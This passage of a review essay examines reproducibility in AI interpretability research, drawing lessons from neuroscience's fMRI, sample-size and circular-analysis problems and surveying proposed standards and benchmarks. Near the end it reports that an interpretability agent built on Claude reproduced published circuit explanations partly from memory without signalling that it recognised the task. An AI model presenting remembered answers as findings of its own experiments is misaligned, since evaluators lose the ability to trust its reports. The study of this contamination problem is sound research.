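Most of these near-matches come from the soft-frozen version, whose directions are only partly random. Its cosine limit of 0.8 lets a direction turn by up to 37 degrees, so one that starts perpendicular to a target can reach a cosine of 0.6 with it. Two random directions in this model's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. The fully frozen versions were clearly worse at reconstruction, explaining 58% and 60% of the variance, compared with 79% for the soft-frozen SAE and 85% for an ordinary one. They also scored about 0.6 on editing facts.

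The fully frozen versions still detected concepts well. With a random dictionary, the best single feature was 70% accurate, the same as in an ordinary SAE, and with a random encoder it was 65% accurate. The test picks the best of 73,728 features, so some will match a concept by luck. High accuracy on this test is therefore poor evidence that an SAE has learned the right features.

Korznikov and colleagues also made artificial data from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others. Four types of SAE each explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the features, almost all common ones. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. When all the features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. Good reconstruction therefore doesn't show whether an SAE has recovered the features. The researchers present their results as a criticism of the tests, not of SAEs in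 general.

### Methods that can build what they look for

Causal experiments can also succeed on random networks. Causal abstraction starts with a proposed algorithm and looks for its intermediate steps inside a network. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, applied it to the indirect-object task. Their algorithm had one intermediate variable, which recorded whether the second half of the sentence had the form "A gave to B" or "B gave to A". The test has four steps:

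1. Translate a layer's activations into new coordinates and assign some of them to the variable.
2. Run the network on two sentences and copy those coordinates from one run into the other.
3. Translate back and let the network finish.
4. Check whether it outputs the name that the algorithm would give after the same swap.

Researchers train the translation to make the answers in step 4 correct as often as possible. They usually allow only linear translations, though the definition of causal abstraction does not require this. Sutter and colleagues proved that if any translation is allowed, every algorithm fits every network that solves the task, under fairly mild assumptions. The main ones are that each layer preserves all the information about the input and that, for each possible output, some setting of the layer's activations produces it.

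In the experiments, such a translation could be learned from limited data, which the theorem does not guarantee. With a flexible nonlinear translation, the algorithm fitted randomly initialised Pythia models almost perfectly on held-out sentences, even though those models could not do the task. In the 410-million-parameter model, the fit was nearly perfect throughout training, although the model began to learn the task only around step 3,000. Linear translations came close to a perfect fit only once the model was fully trained.

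The flexible translation can itself perform the computation that researchers attribute to the network, as the nonlinear probe did when it computed disc colours in Othello-GPT. Studies that used linear translations are less prone to this problem, but their conclusions depend on the assumption that the network stores the variable linearly, which the test does not establish.

Pruning can also produce a circuit that the original model did not use. In 2025, Gao and colleagues trained transformers in which most weights are zero, then removed components until only a small circuit for each task remained. Another researcher rebuilt the method and confirmed that these models usually had smaller circuits than ordinary ones, and that the circuits looked interpretable. The researcher then pruned a model for a nonsense task, in which it had to continue a sentence about a man with "is" and one about a woman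 with "when". Pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was more than 95% accurate. The sensible version of the task, with "he" and "she", needed about ten nodes. There was no reason for the model to have learned the nonsense rule, so pruning must have assembled the circuit from parts that normally do something else.

A second test used sentences about two people, where the correct pronoun, "him" or "her", referred to the first person. The two people had different genders in every pruning example, so choosing the opposite of the second person's gender also worked. The researcher pruned the model 100 times with different random seeds and kept the 77 circuits that did well. On new sentences about two people of the same gender, the full model was right 81% of the time, but many of the circuits were almost always wrong. Those circuits had relied on the second person's gender, which can't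 have been the full model's main method.

A nonsense task is often a better control for circuits than random weights. A random network normally has no behaviour to explain, so a circuit can pass that control just by reproducing the trained model's behaviour.

### Four kinds of error

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* divides such problems into four kinds, because they need different remedies:

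- **Estimation error:** the result depends on the sample, seed or settings, or the analysis omits a correction, as with the salmon.
- **Misspecification:** even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits badly. A single truth direction, for example, cannot cope with negated statements.
- **Non-identifiability:** several incompatible explanations fit equally well.
- **A measure that does not match the claim:** for example, a probe shows that information is present, and the researcher reports that the network uses it.

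More data and proper statistics reduce estimation error, and controls using random networks reveal many cases where a measure doesn't support the claim based on it. The paper treats non-identifiability as the deeper problem, because more precise measurement cannot distinguish between explanations that predict the same result.

Passing a random-network control does not solve this problem either, because it shows only that training produced what the method found. Untrained networks cannot combine card shuffles, so both early explanations of how trained networks do it would presumably have passed. The lie detectors that gave higher scores to obedient wrong answers had also detected something the model had learned other than honesty.

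### How many explanations fit one small network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, counted the explanations for a network they had trained to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one input is 1. The network had two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output, so it was small enough for them to try every possible circuit. They found 85 that computed XOR perfectly.

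They then tried to interpret each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate. Each circuit had about 536 consistent interpretations on average, for a total of more than 45,000. A single neuron can have two interpretations if, for example, its activity is 0.6 when both inputs are 0, 0.2 when one of them is 1, and −0.2 when both are 1. If activity above 0.4 counts as "yes", the neuron detects that neither input is 1. If activity above 0 counts as "yes", it detects that the inputs are not both 1, and nothing in its activity favours either cut-off.

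Starting from an algorithm also gave more than one answer. Méloux and colleagues took two algorithms for XOR and found 159 ways to locate their steps in the network, all with perfect scores on swapping tests like those in causal abstraction.

The totals overstate the disagreement. In another network of the same size, the valid algorithms include "at least one, and not both" and "not (both or neither)". These use the same neurons and differ only in which activity counts as "yes". But the network also has two neurons that could each supply "at least one", so the location of that step is ambiguous.

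The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers went from two neurons to five. Training one network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, up to about four gates. In a bigger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. Language models are far larger but also perform far more tasks, so these experiments do not establish how ambiguous their circuits are.

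### Too little evidence or too many mechanisms

Explanations can be non-identifiable for two reasons. One is underspecification, where there is too little evidence to choose between explanations, as when many probes or dictionaries fit the same activations. Allowing only simpler explanations can help. The other is overdetermination, where the network contains several mechanisms that are each sufficient for the behaviour. For example, GPT-2 small has backup heads that take over when the name mover heads are missing. More targeted interventions are the main remedy for overdetermination, because a preference for simplicity may discard one of the real mechanisms.

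*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* illustrates overdetermination with a network in which two nodes, A and B, both copy the input *X*, and the output is 1 if either node is 1. A candidate circuit keeps some nodes and sets the rest to 0:

| | *X* = 0 | *X* = 1 | *X* = 0, A forced to 1 | *X* = 0, B forced to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full network | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Circuit with A only | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
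| Circuit with B only | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Circuit with A and B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

All three circuits are perfectly faithful on ordinary inputs. Choosing the smallest circuit leaves a tie between A and B, which simplicity cannot break because the two nodes are interchangeable. Forcing each node to 1 in turn rules out both small circuits. In a large network, however, researchers do not know in advance which interventions will distinguish the candidate circuits. The XOR network had 159 solutions that passed every swap.

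Méloux and colleagues point out that a unique explanation may be unnecessary if the aim is only to predict or control behaviour. Even then, the choice of circuit can matter. The A-only circuit predicts every ordinary output correctly, but if an engineer removed A to stop the behaviour, the network would still give the same answers.

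## What neuroscience found when it measured its own reproducibility

The dead salmon study showed what can happen when researchers skip a statistical correction. *Can parametric statistical methods be trusted for fMRI based group studies?* (Eklund, Nichols and Knutsson, 2015) tested whether the corrections built into neuroscience's standard software worked, using scans of people that contained no real effect to detect.

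### False positives in standard software

Functional MRI (fMRI) tracks blood oxygen as a stand-in for neural activity. Eklund and colleagues took public scans of 396 healthy people resting in the scanner without a task. They drew random groups, pretended that everyone had alternated between activity and rest on a fixed schedule, and looked for brain responses to this imaginary task or for differences between two groups. They repeated this 1.92 million times with the three most common software packages and many settings. If the software's corrections for multiple comparisons worked, about 5% of the analyses would contain at least one false positive.

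Tests of single voxels gave false positives in at most 5% of analyses, but most researchers tested clusters. In a cluster test, the software keeps every voxel above a first threshold, joins neighbouring ones into clusters, and checks whether any cluster is larger than noise would produce. With a lenient first threshold (*p* = 0.01), up to 60% of analyses contained a false positive. A stricter threshold (*p* = 0.001) produced far fewer. Many researchers also used a rule of thumb that accepted any cluster of at least ten voxels at the stricter threshold, which gave false positives in 50% to 90% of analyses with all but one of the tools.

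The software assumed that the correlation between voxels fades quickly with distance. In real scans the correlation extends further, so noise forms bigger clusters than this assumption predicts. A permutation test avoids the assumption by shuffling the group labels many times and recording how large the clusters become by chance. In two-group comparisons, its false-positive rate was close to 5%.

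*Cluster failure* (2016), the published version of the study, extended the test to 3 million analyses. In its summary, which Gelman (2016) quotes in *fMRI clusterf*, the researchers gave a false-positive rate of up to 70% and wrote that their results called some 40,000 studies into question. That was roughly the entire fMRI literature. Nichols soon regretted the number and published a rough estimate of his own in the NISOx blog's *Errata for Cluster failure* (2016):

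| Papers | Share of the row above | Number |
|---|---|---|
| All fMRI papers | | 40,000 |
| With original data | 80% | 32,000 |
| Corrected for multiple comparisons | 59% | 18,900 |
| Tested clusters | 79% | 14,900 |
| Used a first threshold of 0.01 or more lenient | 24% | 3,600 |

About 13,000 other papers had applied no correction. The journal first declined to print an erratum, on the grounds that it changed the interpretation and not the facts, but later agreed. Eklund, Knutsson and Nichols (2018), in *Cluster failure revisited*, estimated that about 2,500 of 23,000 papers used the worst setting.

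Even these papers are not necessarily wrong, because a strong effect would survive a better test, though a result that only just reached significance might not. *Analysis of family‐wise error rates in statistical parametric mapping* objects that cluster tests fail only with a lenient threshold and that this was already well known. But Nichols notes that the error rate was almost always above 5% even with the strict threshold. And even though the problem was known, 115 of the 480 papers behind the last row of the table used a lenient threshold.

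### Seventy teams and one dataset

Correct software still leaves the analyst many choices. The Neuroimaging Analysis Replication and Prediction Study, published in 2020, gave 70 teams the same scans of 108 people making decisions about gambles. Each team answered nine yes/no questions about whether a particular brain region responded to some aspect of the task (*Statistical inference for same data meta-analysis in neuroimaging multiverse analyzes*).

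No two teams analysed the data in the same way, and their answers varied considerably. Their underlying maps, which give a score for every voxel before any threshold is applied, agreed much more closely. Even teams with highly correlated maps sometimes gave different answers. This can easily happen when a result lies near the cut-off. If one team scores a region at 3.2, another scores it at 3.0 and both require 3.1, the first will answer "yes" and the second "no" on nearly identical evidence.

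When the organisers combined the maps statistically, they found significant activity in regions where the teams' data agreed. They ran prediction markets in which researchers bet on how many teams would report each result. The traders, including those who had analysed the data themselves, expected too many positive findings.

The organisers linked some of the variation to particular steps in the analysis, but Germani, Fromont and colleagues (2025), in *HCP Multi-Pipeline*, call the root causes an open question. To help answer it, they released the results of 24 typical analysis procedures applied to the same 1,080 people.

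### Circular selection

An analysis can also go wrong by using the same data to choose what to measure and then to measure it. Suppose a researcher correlates the activity of thousands of voxels with a personality score in 20 people. Even if the data are pure noise, a few voxels will pass a significance threshold of one in 1,000, which with 20 people requires a correlation of at least 0.68 in size. The average strength of the correlation in those voxels will then be above 0.68, because only voxels that strongly correlated were selected. If the researcher instead chose the voxels using half of the data and measured their correlations in the other half, the average would be near zero.

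In 2009, Vul and colleagues pointed out this problem in studies linking brain activity to behaviour. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists the resulting inflated correlations among the main causes of neuroscience's unreliable findings. Even with circular selection, a voxel that passes a threshold properly adjusted for the number of tests is still good evidence of some correlation, though the reported size is too large.

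In *Circular and unified analysis in network neuroscience*, Rubinov describes a second kind of circularity, in which researchers present existing knowledge as a new discovery. They propose a new property of brain networks, then test for it by comparing the brain with a random network that lacks some of the brain's known features. If those features automatically produce the new property, the brain will always pass the test.

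Rubinov demonstrates this with an artificial network and an invented property, a "controllable core" of regions that need little stimulation to become active. The network scored 3.02 on this property. Random networks with the same number of connections per region scored 2.72, a highly significant difference. The difference disappeared when the random networks also had the same known clusters of regions, which raised their score to 3.00, so the core was real but followed from the clusters. In a sample of papers from ten journals over five years, Rubinov judged that 56% contained at least one circular analysis. That suggests more than 3,000 affected studies over a decade, though in some of them the circular analysis may have been incidental to the main result.

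This kind of error replicates, so every new brain scan will show the core, just as every retrained network showed the cosets in the dispute over shuffling cards.

### Small samples

A study's statistical power is the probability that it detects a real effect. In 2013, Button and colleagues estimated the power of neuroscience studies from 49 meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies of the same question. They treated each pooled result as the true effect and calculated how often a typical study would have detected it. The median power was 21%.

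Low power obviously means missed discoveries. It also makes the positive findings less credible. Suppose researchers test 1,000 hypotheses, of which 200 are true, and accept a 5% false-positive rate:

| | Power of 80% | Power of 21% |
|---|---|---|
| True effects detected | 160 | 42 |
| False positives | 40 | 40 |
| Share of positive findings that are true | 80% | 51% |

The result also depends on how many of the hypotheses were true to begin with and on the researchers' biases, as *Empirical assessment of published effect sizes and power* points out.

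Nord, Valton and colleagues (2017), in *Power-up*, recalculated the power of all 730 studies in Button and colleagues' sample. The overall median was similar, at 23%, but the median by field was 11% for studies of single candidate genes, 32% for brain imaging and 50% for psychology. The overall median was low partly because the sample included studies from meta-analyses that found no effect. The calculated power of such studies is close to 5% however large they are, because there is nothing to detect. Without them the median rose to 30%, which is still low. Some studies had almost no chance of detecting an effect, while others had excellent power.

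Smaller effects require larger samples to detect. In *Reproducible brain-wide association studies require thousands of individuals*, Marek, Tervo-Clemmens and colleagues (2022) examined studies that relate differences between people's brains to differences in traits such as cognitive ability or psychiatric symptoms. They combined three datasets totalling about 50,000 people. In the main analysis, with 3,928 children, the median correlation was 0.01, and only the strongest 1% of associations exceeded 0.06. The largest correlation that replicated was 0.16.

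The median study in a public archive of brain scans had 23 participants. With 25 participants, a correlation must reach about 0.40 to be significant, so a study of that size can only detect a true correlation of 0.06 by overstating it more than sixfold. A second study will then probably find a much smaller correlation and count as a failed replication. In Marek and colleagues' data, about 5% of associations replicated in samples of fewer than 500 people, and 25% in samples of nearly 2,000.

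Correcting for multiple comparisons made replication harder. To have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.06, a study needs about 2,200 people without the correction and 9,500 with it. Stricter thresholds exclude more false positives, but in a small study the results that still pass are the most exaggerated.

Marek and colleagues also trained models that combine many brain measurements to predict a trait. The correlation between predicted and actual values averaged 0.46 in the people used for training but only 0.17 in new people. Spisak, Bingel and Wager (2023), in *Multivariate BWAS can be replicable with moderate sample sizes*, replied that the 0.46 was circular because it came from testing the models on their own training data. When they shuffled the traits at random, models evaluated this way still reached a correlation of about 0.5.

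The usual remedy is cross-validation, which trains a model on part of the sample, tests it on the rest, and repeats this with different parts. When Spisak and colleagues used cross-validation, the inflation disappeared, and 75 to 500 people were enough for five of the six traits they tried. But they used a high-quality dataset and a better prediction method, and one of the six traits was age. With Marek and colleagues' method, fewer than 500 people were enough for only three of the six.

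The two teams agree that other designs need far fewer people. A task, a treatment or damage to a brain region often has a large effect, and researchers can scan the same person repeatedly. Spisak and colleagues cite a brain pattern for physical pain that came from 20 people and held up in more than 600 others, across 20 independent studies.

### One recording in many laboratories

A different way to test reproducibility is to have many laboratories make the same measurement. The International Brain Laboratory, a collaboration of 21 laboratories, wanted to map activity across the whole mouse brain during decisions. No laboratory could do this alone, so the team needed to know whether recordings from different laboratories were interchangeable. Anne Churchland, a member, describes how they tested this in *Reproducibility is a team sport*, published in The Transmitter.

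The laboratories standardised their instruments and training procedures, but mice bred in-house still behaved differently from mice bought from the supplier. The team had to address this difference before behaviour matched across laboratories. Experimenters then inserted at least one electrode into each mouse at the same coordinates, making 121 insertions in total. Some missed their target completely. Mouse brains vary in size, and experimenters sometimes moved the electrode slightly to avoid a blood vessel.

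After the team applied strict quality rules and kept only recordings from verified locations, the activity was similar enough that machine-learning classifiers could not identify which laboratory a recording came from. Single neurons still varied. Researchers could decode information from a whole population of neurons with consistent accuracy across laboratories, but the proportion of neurons that responded to a given event often differed.

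Churchland advises setting quality rules early and enforcing them even when that means discarding hard-won data. If researchers choose the rules after seeing which recordings disagree, they can create agreement by excluding those recordings, which is another form of circular selection.

### A test with a known answer

Large samples, correct software and strict quality rules make a measurement more dependable, but the analysis may still fail to explain how the system works. In 2017, Jonas and Kording applied popular neuroscience methods to a computer chip with a design that engineers fully understand. They had ideal data, but by Rubinov's account the methods could not explain how the chip worked.

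Suppose a chip runs two games, and only one of them needs to multiply. Ablating, or disabling, a component of the multiplier stops that game and leaves the other running. A researcher who knows nothing about the design might conclude that the component is specialised for that game. That conclusion would be wrong, even though the experiment would give the same result on every copy of the chip.

Interpretability researchers work with similarly complete data, so this study is a more relevant warning for them than the studies about noise and sample size. Their tests of methods against known answers have had mixed results. Automated methods recovered the circuit in Miller and colleagues' synthetic network, but sparse autoencoders missed most of the features that Korznikov and colleagues had built into artificial data.

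### What carries over to artificial networks

Several of neuroscience's difficulties disappear in artificial networks. Differences in brain size can make researchers miss the region they are targeting in an animal, but every copy of GPT-2 small has the same weights, so head 7 in layer 10 is always in the same place. Researchers can record every activation instead of a sample of neurons. They can also run the same input with and without an intervention, whereas a mouse never makes exactly the same decision twice.

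Controls are also cheaper and less ambiguous for neural networks than for brains. Eklund and colleagues had to assume that resting brains contained no response to a task, which critics disputed, whereas a network with random weights has certainly learned nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists other controls, such as randomising one block of layers, rotating the activations at random or using a checkpoint from partway through training. These controls test different things. A partly trained checkpoint, for example, can show whether a finding appears before the network can do the task.

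Rubinov's argument supports using stricter controls, such as the one that keeps the trained embeddings and randomises only the later layers. That control serves the same purpose as Rubinov's random networks with realistic clusters.

Analytic flexibility remains a problem. Mahale's comparison of 15,840 combinations of prompts and settings is a one-person version of the study with 70 teams, but its outcome was less reassuring. The teams' maps often agreed before anyone applied a threshold, while Mahale's circuits barely agreed even in what they did. Comparing the full lists of edge scores before applying a threshold would show how much of the disagreement between circuits comes from the threshold alone.

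Circular selection also remains a problem. A researcher who uses the same prompts to choose a circuit's edges and to measure its faithfulness will tend to overstate the faithfulness. The same bias arises when a researcher picks the best of many thousands of features, or the best layer and strength for steering, and then reports its performance on the trials used to pick it. Interpretability researchers have less excuse for this than neuroscientists, because they can easily get new prompts, while neuroscientists may need to scan more people.

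Interpretability also shares neuroscience's problem of reverse inference, which means inferring what a person is thinking or feeling from activity in a brain region. Suppose 10 of every 100 experiments involve fear, and a region is active in 80% of those and 20% of the others. The region is then active in eight experiments with fear and 18 without it, so only 31% of the experiments in which it is active involve fear. A feature's label can mislead in the same way, because a feature that responds reliably to coffee may still be active mostly on something else.

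Sample size is harder to compare. Wang and colleagues tested GPT-2 small on 100,000 prompts but studied only that one network, which in neuroscience would be a single subject with a very large number of trials. Ablation and patching resemble the lesion and task experiments for which Marek and colleagues consider small samples adequate, since the effects are often large and the network serves as its own comparison. One network is therefore enough to support a claim about that network.

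Five training runs are not enough to support a claim about what training generally produces. If only 55% of runs led to a certain mechanism, five runs in a row would still show it about 5% of the time. The five successes out of five in Nanda and colleagues' work on modular addition are thus compatible with a mechanism that nearly half of all networks lack. With 50 successes out of 50, the same calculation gives 94% instead of 55%. Testing more prompts on the same networks cannot narrow this range, because it adds no training runs.

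### Whether the reforms worked

Neuroscience has changed its practices since these studies appeared. All three major fMRI packages now support permutation tests. Researchers share much more data through archives such as OpenNeuro and NeuroVault, according to *On the validity of fMRI mega-analyses using data processed with different pipelines*. Preregistration, which means publishing the analysis plan in advance, has also become more common. In *Have We Solved the Replicability Crisis?*, a panel of cognitive neuroscience experts welcomes these changes but concludes that incentives, unreliable measurements and poorly maintained infrastructure still hold the field back.

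There is less evidence that findings have become more reliable. As of September 2021, eight years after Button and colleagues' warning, the median sample size in Marek and colleagues' archive was 23 participants. Some of those studies may have used designs that need few people, but the median is not evidence that large samples had become normal. Analysts' choices also still affect results in other techniques. *fNIRS reproducibility varies with data quality, analysis pipelines, and researcher experience* reports this for fNIRS, which measures brain activity with light.

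Genetics offers a more encouraging precedent, which Marek and colleagues hold up as an example for brain research. Early studies of candidate genes were badly underpowered, and many of the links they reported to psychiatric conditions failed to replicate. Geneticists responded by forming consortia, and their samples grew from fewer than 100 people to more than a million. The field recovered by pooling data, setting strict standards for it, and using better statistics.

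Counting successful replications before and after a reform seems the obvious way to measure progress, but Buzbas and Devezer (2026), in *The Difference Between "Replicable" and "Not Replicable" Is Not Itself Scientifically Replicable*, show that such counts are less informative than they look. A theory usually leaves many details of an experiment open, and the chance of success can depend on how researchers fill them in. Suppose *m* replications all share the same choices. The variance of the observed success rate around the average for all valid choices is then

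*μ*(1 − *μ*) × [1/*m* + *ρ*(*m* − 1)/*m*]

where *μ* is that average and *ρ*, between 0 and 1, measures how much the success rate differs from one set of choices to another. More replications shrink the first term in the brackets but not the second. If *μ* is 0.5 and *ρ* is only 0.1, the standard deviation never falls below 0.16, so even an endless series of replications could easily show a success rate of 30% or 70%.

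Many tests of the indirect-object circuit share one such choice, the use of GPT-2 small. Repeating them a hundred times would give a precise success rate for that model but leave the rate for language models in general almost as uncertain as before. If each replication instead makes its own choices, as Buzbas and Devezer consider more typical, the average success rate becomes easier to estimate. But one yes/no result per experiment is not enough to measure how much the rate depends on those choices. That requires several repetitions under each set of choices, which interpretability researchers can often run in an afternoon.

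## Proposed standards for interpretability evidence

Geneticists had strict standards for data, and other fields of biology have formal reporting rules. Lan and colleagues cite MIAME, a 2001 list of the minimum information researchers should report about a microarray experiment so that others can interpret and repeat it. Interpretability researchers have not agreed on such a list, but several groups have proposed parts of one.

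### Stating the claim

Nobody can repeat a finding without knowing exactly what it claims. Sheng and Fu ask anyone who publishes a circuit to state:

- which graph they extracted, by what rule and with what cut-off;
- how they scored components and broke ties;
- whether they treated the inputs that determine where a head attends as one node or two;
- what random baseline they used;
- whether they are comparing heads, edges or groups of edges;
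- which control experiments limit the interpretation.

Explaining how ties were broken when ranking attention heads takes a paragraph, and omitting it can be a serious problem. In one comparison of two networks, the overlap between the top ten heads was 0.67 when ties were broken by a fixed rule and 0.03 when they were broken at random.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes a more general version. Researchers should declare which questions an explanation has to answer, what kinds of explanation they allow, and how they measure errors. The quality of an explanation *e* is then its average error

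*L*(*e*) = average over questions *q* of *D*(the network's answer to *q*, *e*'s answer to *q*)

where *D* measures how far apart two answers are. For a circuit, the allowed explanations are sets of edges, a question might be what the network outputs when everything outside the set is ablated, and *D* might be the difference in output probabilities. If even the best allowed explanation has a large error, the researchers were looking for the wrong kind of explanation. If several tie for the lowest error, they should report all of them.

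Under the paper's proposal, researchers need not write out the formula, but they should be able to name the three choices when asked. They can still choose questions that favour their preferred explanation, but readers can at least see which questions they chose. Dropping hard questions also cannot make an explanation unique, because every explanation that answers the full list correctly also answers the shortened list correctly. The paper exempts exploratory work, which aims to generate hypotheses rather than test them.

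### How much variation is acceptable

Méloux and colleagues make the most specific statistical proposal. They recommend that researchers resample their prompts at least 100 times, extract a circuit each time, and report the average overlap between the circuits and how much their error varies. A circuit could count as stable if the average overlap, measured by the Jaccard index, is above 0.8. They also recommend that researchers disclose when a circuit appears only under particular settings, and vary the strength of the intervention. In GPT-2 small, for example, adding random noise to the token embeddings gave circuits whose overlap varied most at a noise level of about 0.2.

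Resampling takes little extra computation with EAP and EAP-IG, because a researcher can save each prompt's edge scores once and resample those. For GPT-2 small and 100 prompts, the saved scores are about 3.2 million numbers, or 13 megabytes. A method such as ACDC, in which each decision depends on earlier ones, must be rerun from the start for each sample.

The 0.8 cut-off is open to the objection that it is arbitrary, and Méloux and colleagues call it tentative. A bigger problem is that the same index value can be close to chance in one case and far above it in another. When Sheng and Fu repeatedly extracted circuits from one network and compared groups of connections, the index was 0.78 to 0.80, but random selections of the same size already scored 0.75 to 0.77. The indirect-object circuits in GPT-2 small scored 0.67, which is about 2,000 times the chance level for 20 edges. A cut-off of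 0.8 would therefore almost pass the first result, which is barely better than chance, and reject the second, which is far better than chance.

The threshold is stricter in practice for small circuits, since two 20-edge circuits must share at least 18 edges to pass. A circuit can also be perfectly stable because the method makes the same mistake every time. The index is still worth reporting, but together with its chance level, the circuit's size and a list of the recurring edges.

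### Controls and advance criteria

Random controls also take little compute. According to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, researchers do not need to retrain anything to test a method they apply to a trained network. Shuffling the labels, rotating the activations or randomising one block of layers takes at most one pass through the network per input, and 20 random draws are enough. Choosing a control that matches the claim is harder.

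Jacopin's rhyme experiments in *Planning or Improvisation?* illustrate several of these rules. Jacopin wrote down the criteria for success before the main runs, tried eight steering strengths, and reported every result as an absolute probability alongside the probability before steering. An effect counted as "behavioral" if the injected word reached a probability of at least 0.1, "marginal" from 0.001 to 0.1, and "logit-only" below that. These labels keep a large relative increase in a tiny probability from being mistaken for a large effect.

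Jacopin also calculated the smallest effect each experiment could have detected. When the model wrote the whole line, that minimum ranged from 1.3% to 6.1% of lines. A null result in such an experiment rules out an effect anything like the 70% reported for Claude, but not one of 0.5%.

Two of the criteria fixed in advance were flawed. One required that random directions raise the target word's probability no more than tenfold, but they easily exceeded this limit for common words such as "that", whose starting probabilities were tiny. Another counted a line as a success even if it only repeated the injected word. Jacopin reported both problems, kept the original results and labelled the later recount as exploratory. Advance registration therefore helps mainly by letting readers see which rules changed after the data came in.

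All this ran on one consumer graphics card. Searching a transcoder for rhyme features took three or four minutes, and testing one steering strength took seconds. The published repository includes the saved outputs and scripts that recalculate every table from them in minutes, without a graphics card. Jacopin also recommends recording exact software versions and checking which token a program measures. A software update changed one headline probability from 0.777 to 0.687 with identical weights, and in one case the code had looked up "self" instead of "myself".

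### Checklists and public review

A checklist can enforce such rules without relying on each author's memory. MechEvalAgent's checklist in *The Story is Not the Science* covers code, conclusions, whether effects are large compared with ordinary variation, and whether authors justify their main choices. The most common consistency failure was a missing measure of uncertainty. In 23.3% of projects the plan and the code did not match, and the same share lacked adequate justification for important choices. Human judges needed an average of 2.2 hours per project, and often more than three for repositories written by people. MechEvalAgent usually took under 30 minutes for AI-written projects and about an hour for human-written ones.

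Yes/no items require a definite answer even when the evidence is mixed. The researchers also noticed, but did not measure, that MechEvalAgent could find more problems without the checklist because it was free to explore. A checklist makes evaluations comparable but directs attention away from anything its writers did not foresee. In the dispute over shuffling cards, for example, both early explanations were supported by interventions and would have passed most items.

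Lan and colleagues warn that passing a checklist can create a false sense of rigour, and they want guidelines to change as researchers learn. They propose a public platform where anyone can post replications, negative results and criticism of a paper at any time. This material is now scattered across forums, chat servers and private messages. Researchers would also draft guidelines on the platform and debate them with evidence, much as editors revise a Wikipedia page. The authors also propose a tool to record which assumptions each claim depends on. If someone refuted an assumption, the tool would mark the dependent claims as doubtful and alert the people following them.

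This is the most ambitious proposal and the least tested. Its main drawback is that it takes time from skilled reviewers, who currently get little credit for checking other people's work. Lan and colleagues hope that public reviewing portfolios will change this, but they acknowledge that they have no users yet. To address the worry that standards will stifle new ideas, they propose keeping the requirements minimal and dropping any that nobody can justify.

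### A shared benchmark

Researchers can also remove some of the analyst's choices by testing every method on the same tasks and models. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark with four tasks: identifying indirect objects, arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions and school science questions. It covers four public language models and one that the researchers trained to contain a known circuit. Each prompt comes with fixed corrupted versions, so teams don't get different results because they corrupted it differently. A private test set makes it harder to tune a method to the benchmark. For the indirect-object task, this set uses new names and objects.

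One track evaluates methods for finding circuits. It defines the faithfulness of a circuit *C* in a network *N* as

*f* = (*m*(*C*) − *m*(∅)) / (*m*(*N*) − *m*(∅))

where *m* is the logit difference and ∅ is the network with every component ablated. To avoid rewarding a lucky choice of circuit size, the benchmark measures *f* at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them, and draws a curve. One score is the area under this curve, which rewards circuits that perform the task well. The other is the area between the curve and *f* = 1, which penalises any departure from the full network.

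The two scores can lead to different conclusions. If a method's circuits have a faithfulness of 0.8 over half the range of sizes and 1.2 over the other half, the first score is 1.0, the same as for circuits that always match the network. The second is 0.2 instead of the ideal 0. Using both scores separates finding the parts that help with a task from finding all the parts that affect it, two goals that earlier studies often combined.

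In the first results, attribution methods such as EAP-IG and methods that learn which edges to keep were best at finding circuits. In the other track, where the task is to find features that carry a specific variable, a method trained on labelled examples did best, and SAE features were no better than the individual dimensions of the activations.

MIB tests methods, so a high score does not show that any particular published circuit is right. Using the same corrupted prompts each time also determines which question about the model a circuit answers, however many teams reproduce it. Mueller and colleagues recognise the risk of improving methods only on familiar problems, so they included the two question-answering tasks, which researchers had hardly studied.

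### Who will do the repeating

Standards matter little if nobody repeats the work. Second Look Research, an organisation that repeats AI safety studies and publishes the code, ran a summer fellowship to do this in 2026. Its fellows found that some of the original code was incomplete, used different settings from the paper or had never been public. Once they had a working version, they could often run it on a new model with one command.

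The organisation therefore planned a pilot for that autumn. When a company released a model, a part-time undergraduate would run selected experiments overnight, and a more experienced colleague would review the write-up before publication. Most papers would cost between nothing and $5,000 in computing to rerun. Reruns also require staff time, and the fellows sometimes spent longer writing up the results than doing the engineering.

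Most of the organisation's examples concern model outputs, including written reasoning, which outsiders can test even on a closed model. A published experiment can lose its value if a later model was trained on the paper and recognises the scenario. Private versions of the prompts would help, but somebody has to create and maintain them.

AI agents could do much more of this work, as MechEvalAgent's speed suggests, but they may have memorized the published answers. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) gave an agent built on Claude Opus 4.1 the components of six published circuits and asked it to work out what each one did. The agent had 20 prompts for each task and tools for patching and viewing attention. Its explanations agreed fairly well with the published ones. But when the researchers asked Claude about the indirect-object circuit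 without letting it run experiments, it listed many of the heads and their roles from memory.

Nothing in the agent's work made it obvious that it was drawing on memory of the original paper. It did not mention recognising the task, mostly used different terms from the paper, and still made mistakes. To test whether it relied on its experiments at all, Haklay and colleagues mixed the real results with scrambled ones. The explanations became much worse once more than 70% of the mixture was scrambled, so the agent was not relying on memory alone. With less scrambling, the explanations barely changed, which could mean either that the agent was remembering or that it could still see the pattern.

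The published answer can also be wrong. One head in Pythia-160M had been labelled a previous-token head, but in a test on 150 passages it attended most to the previous token only 42% of the time. An agent that correctly disagreed with the label would have been marked wrong. Haklay and colleagues propose an alternative that needs no published answer. If two heads do the same job, swapping their weights should hardly change the model's output, so researchers can use swaps to test whether an agent has grouped the heads sensibly.

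Another safeguard is to test the agent on a retrained network. When GPT-2 small is retrained from a new seed, different heads perform the task, so a memorised list of heads does not apply. The agent could still remember the general algorithm, but it would have to find the heads by experiment.
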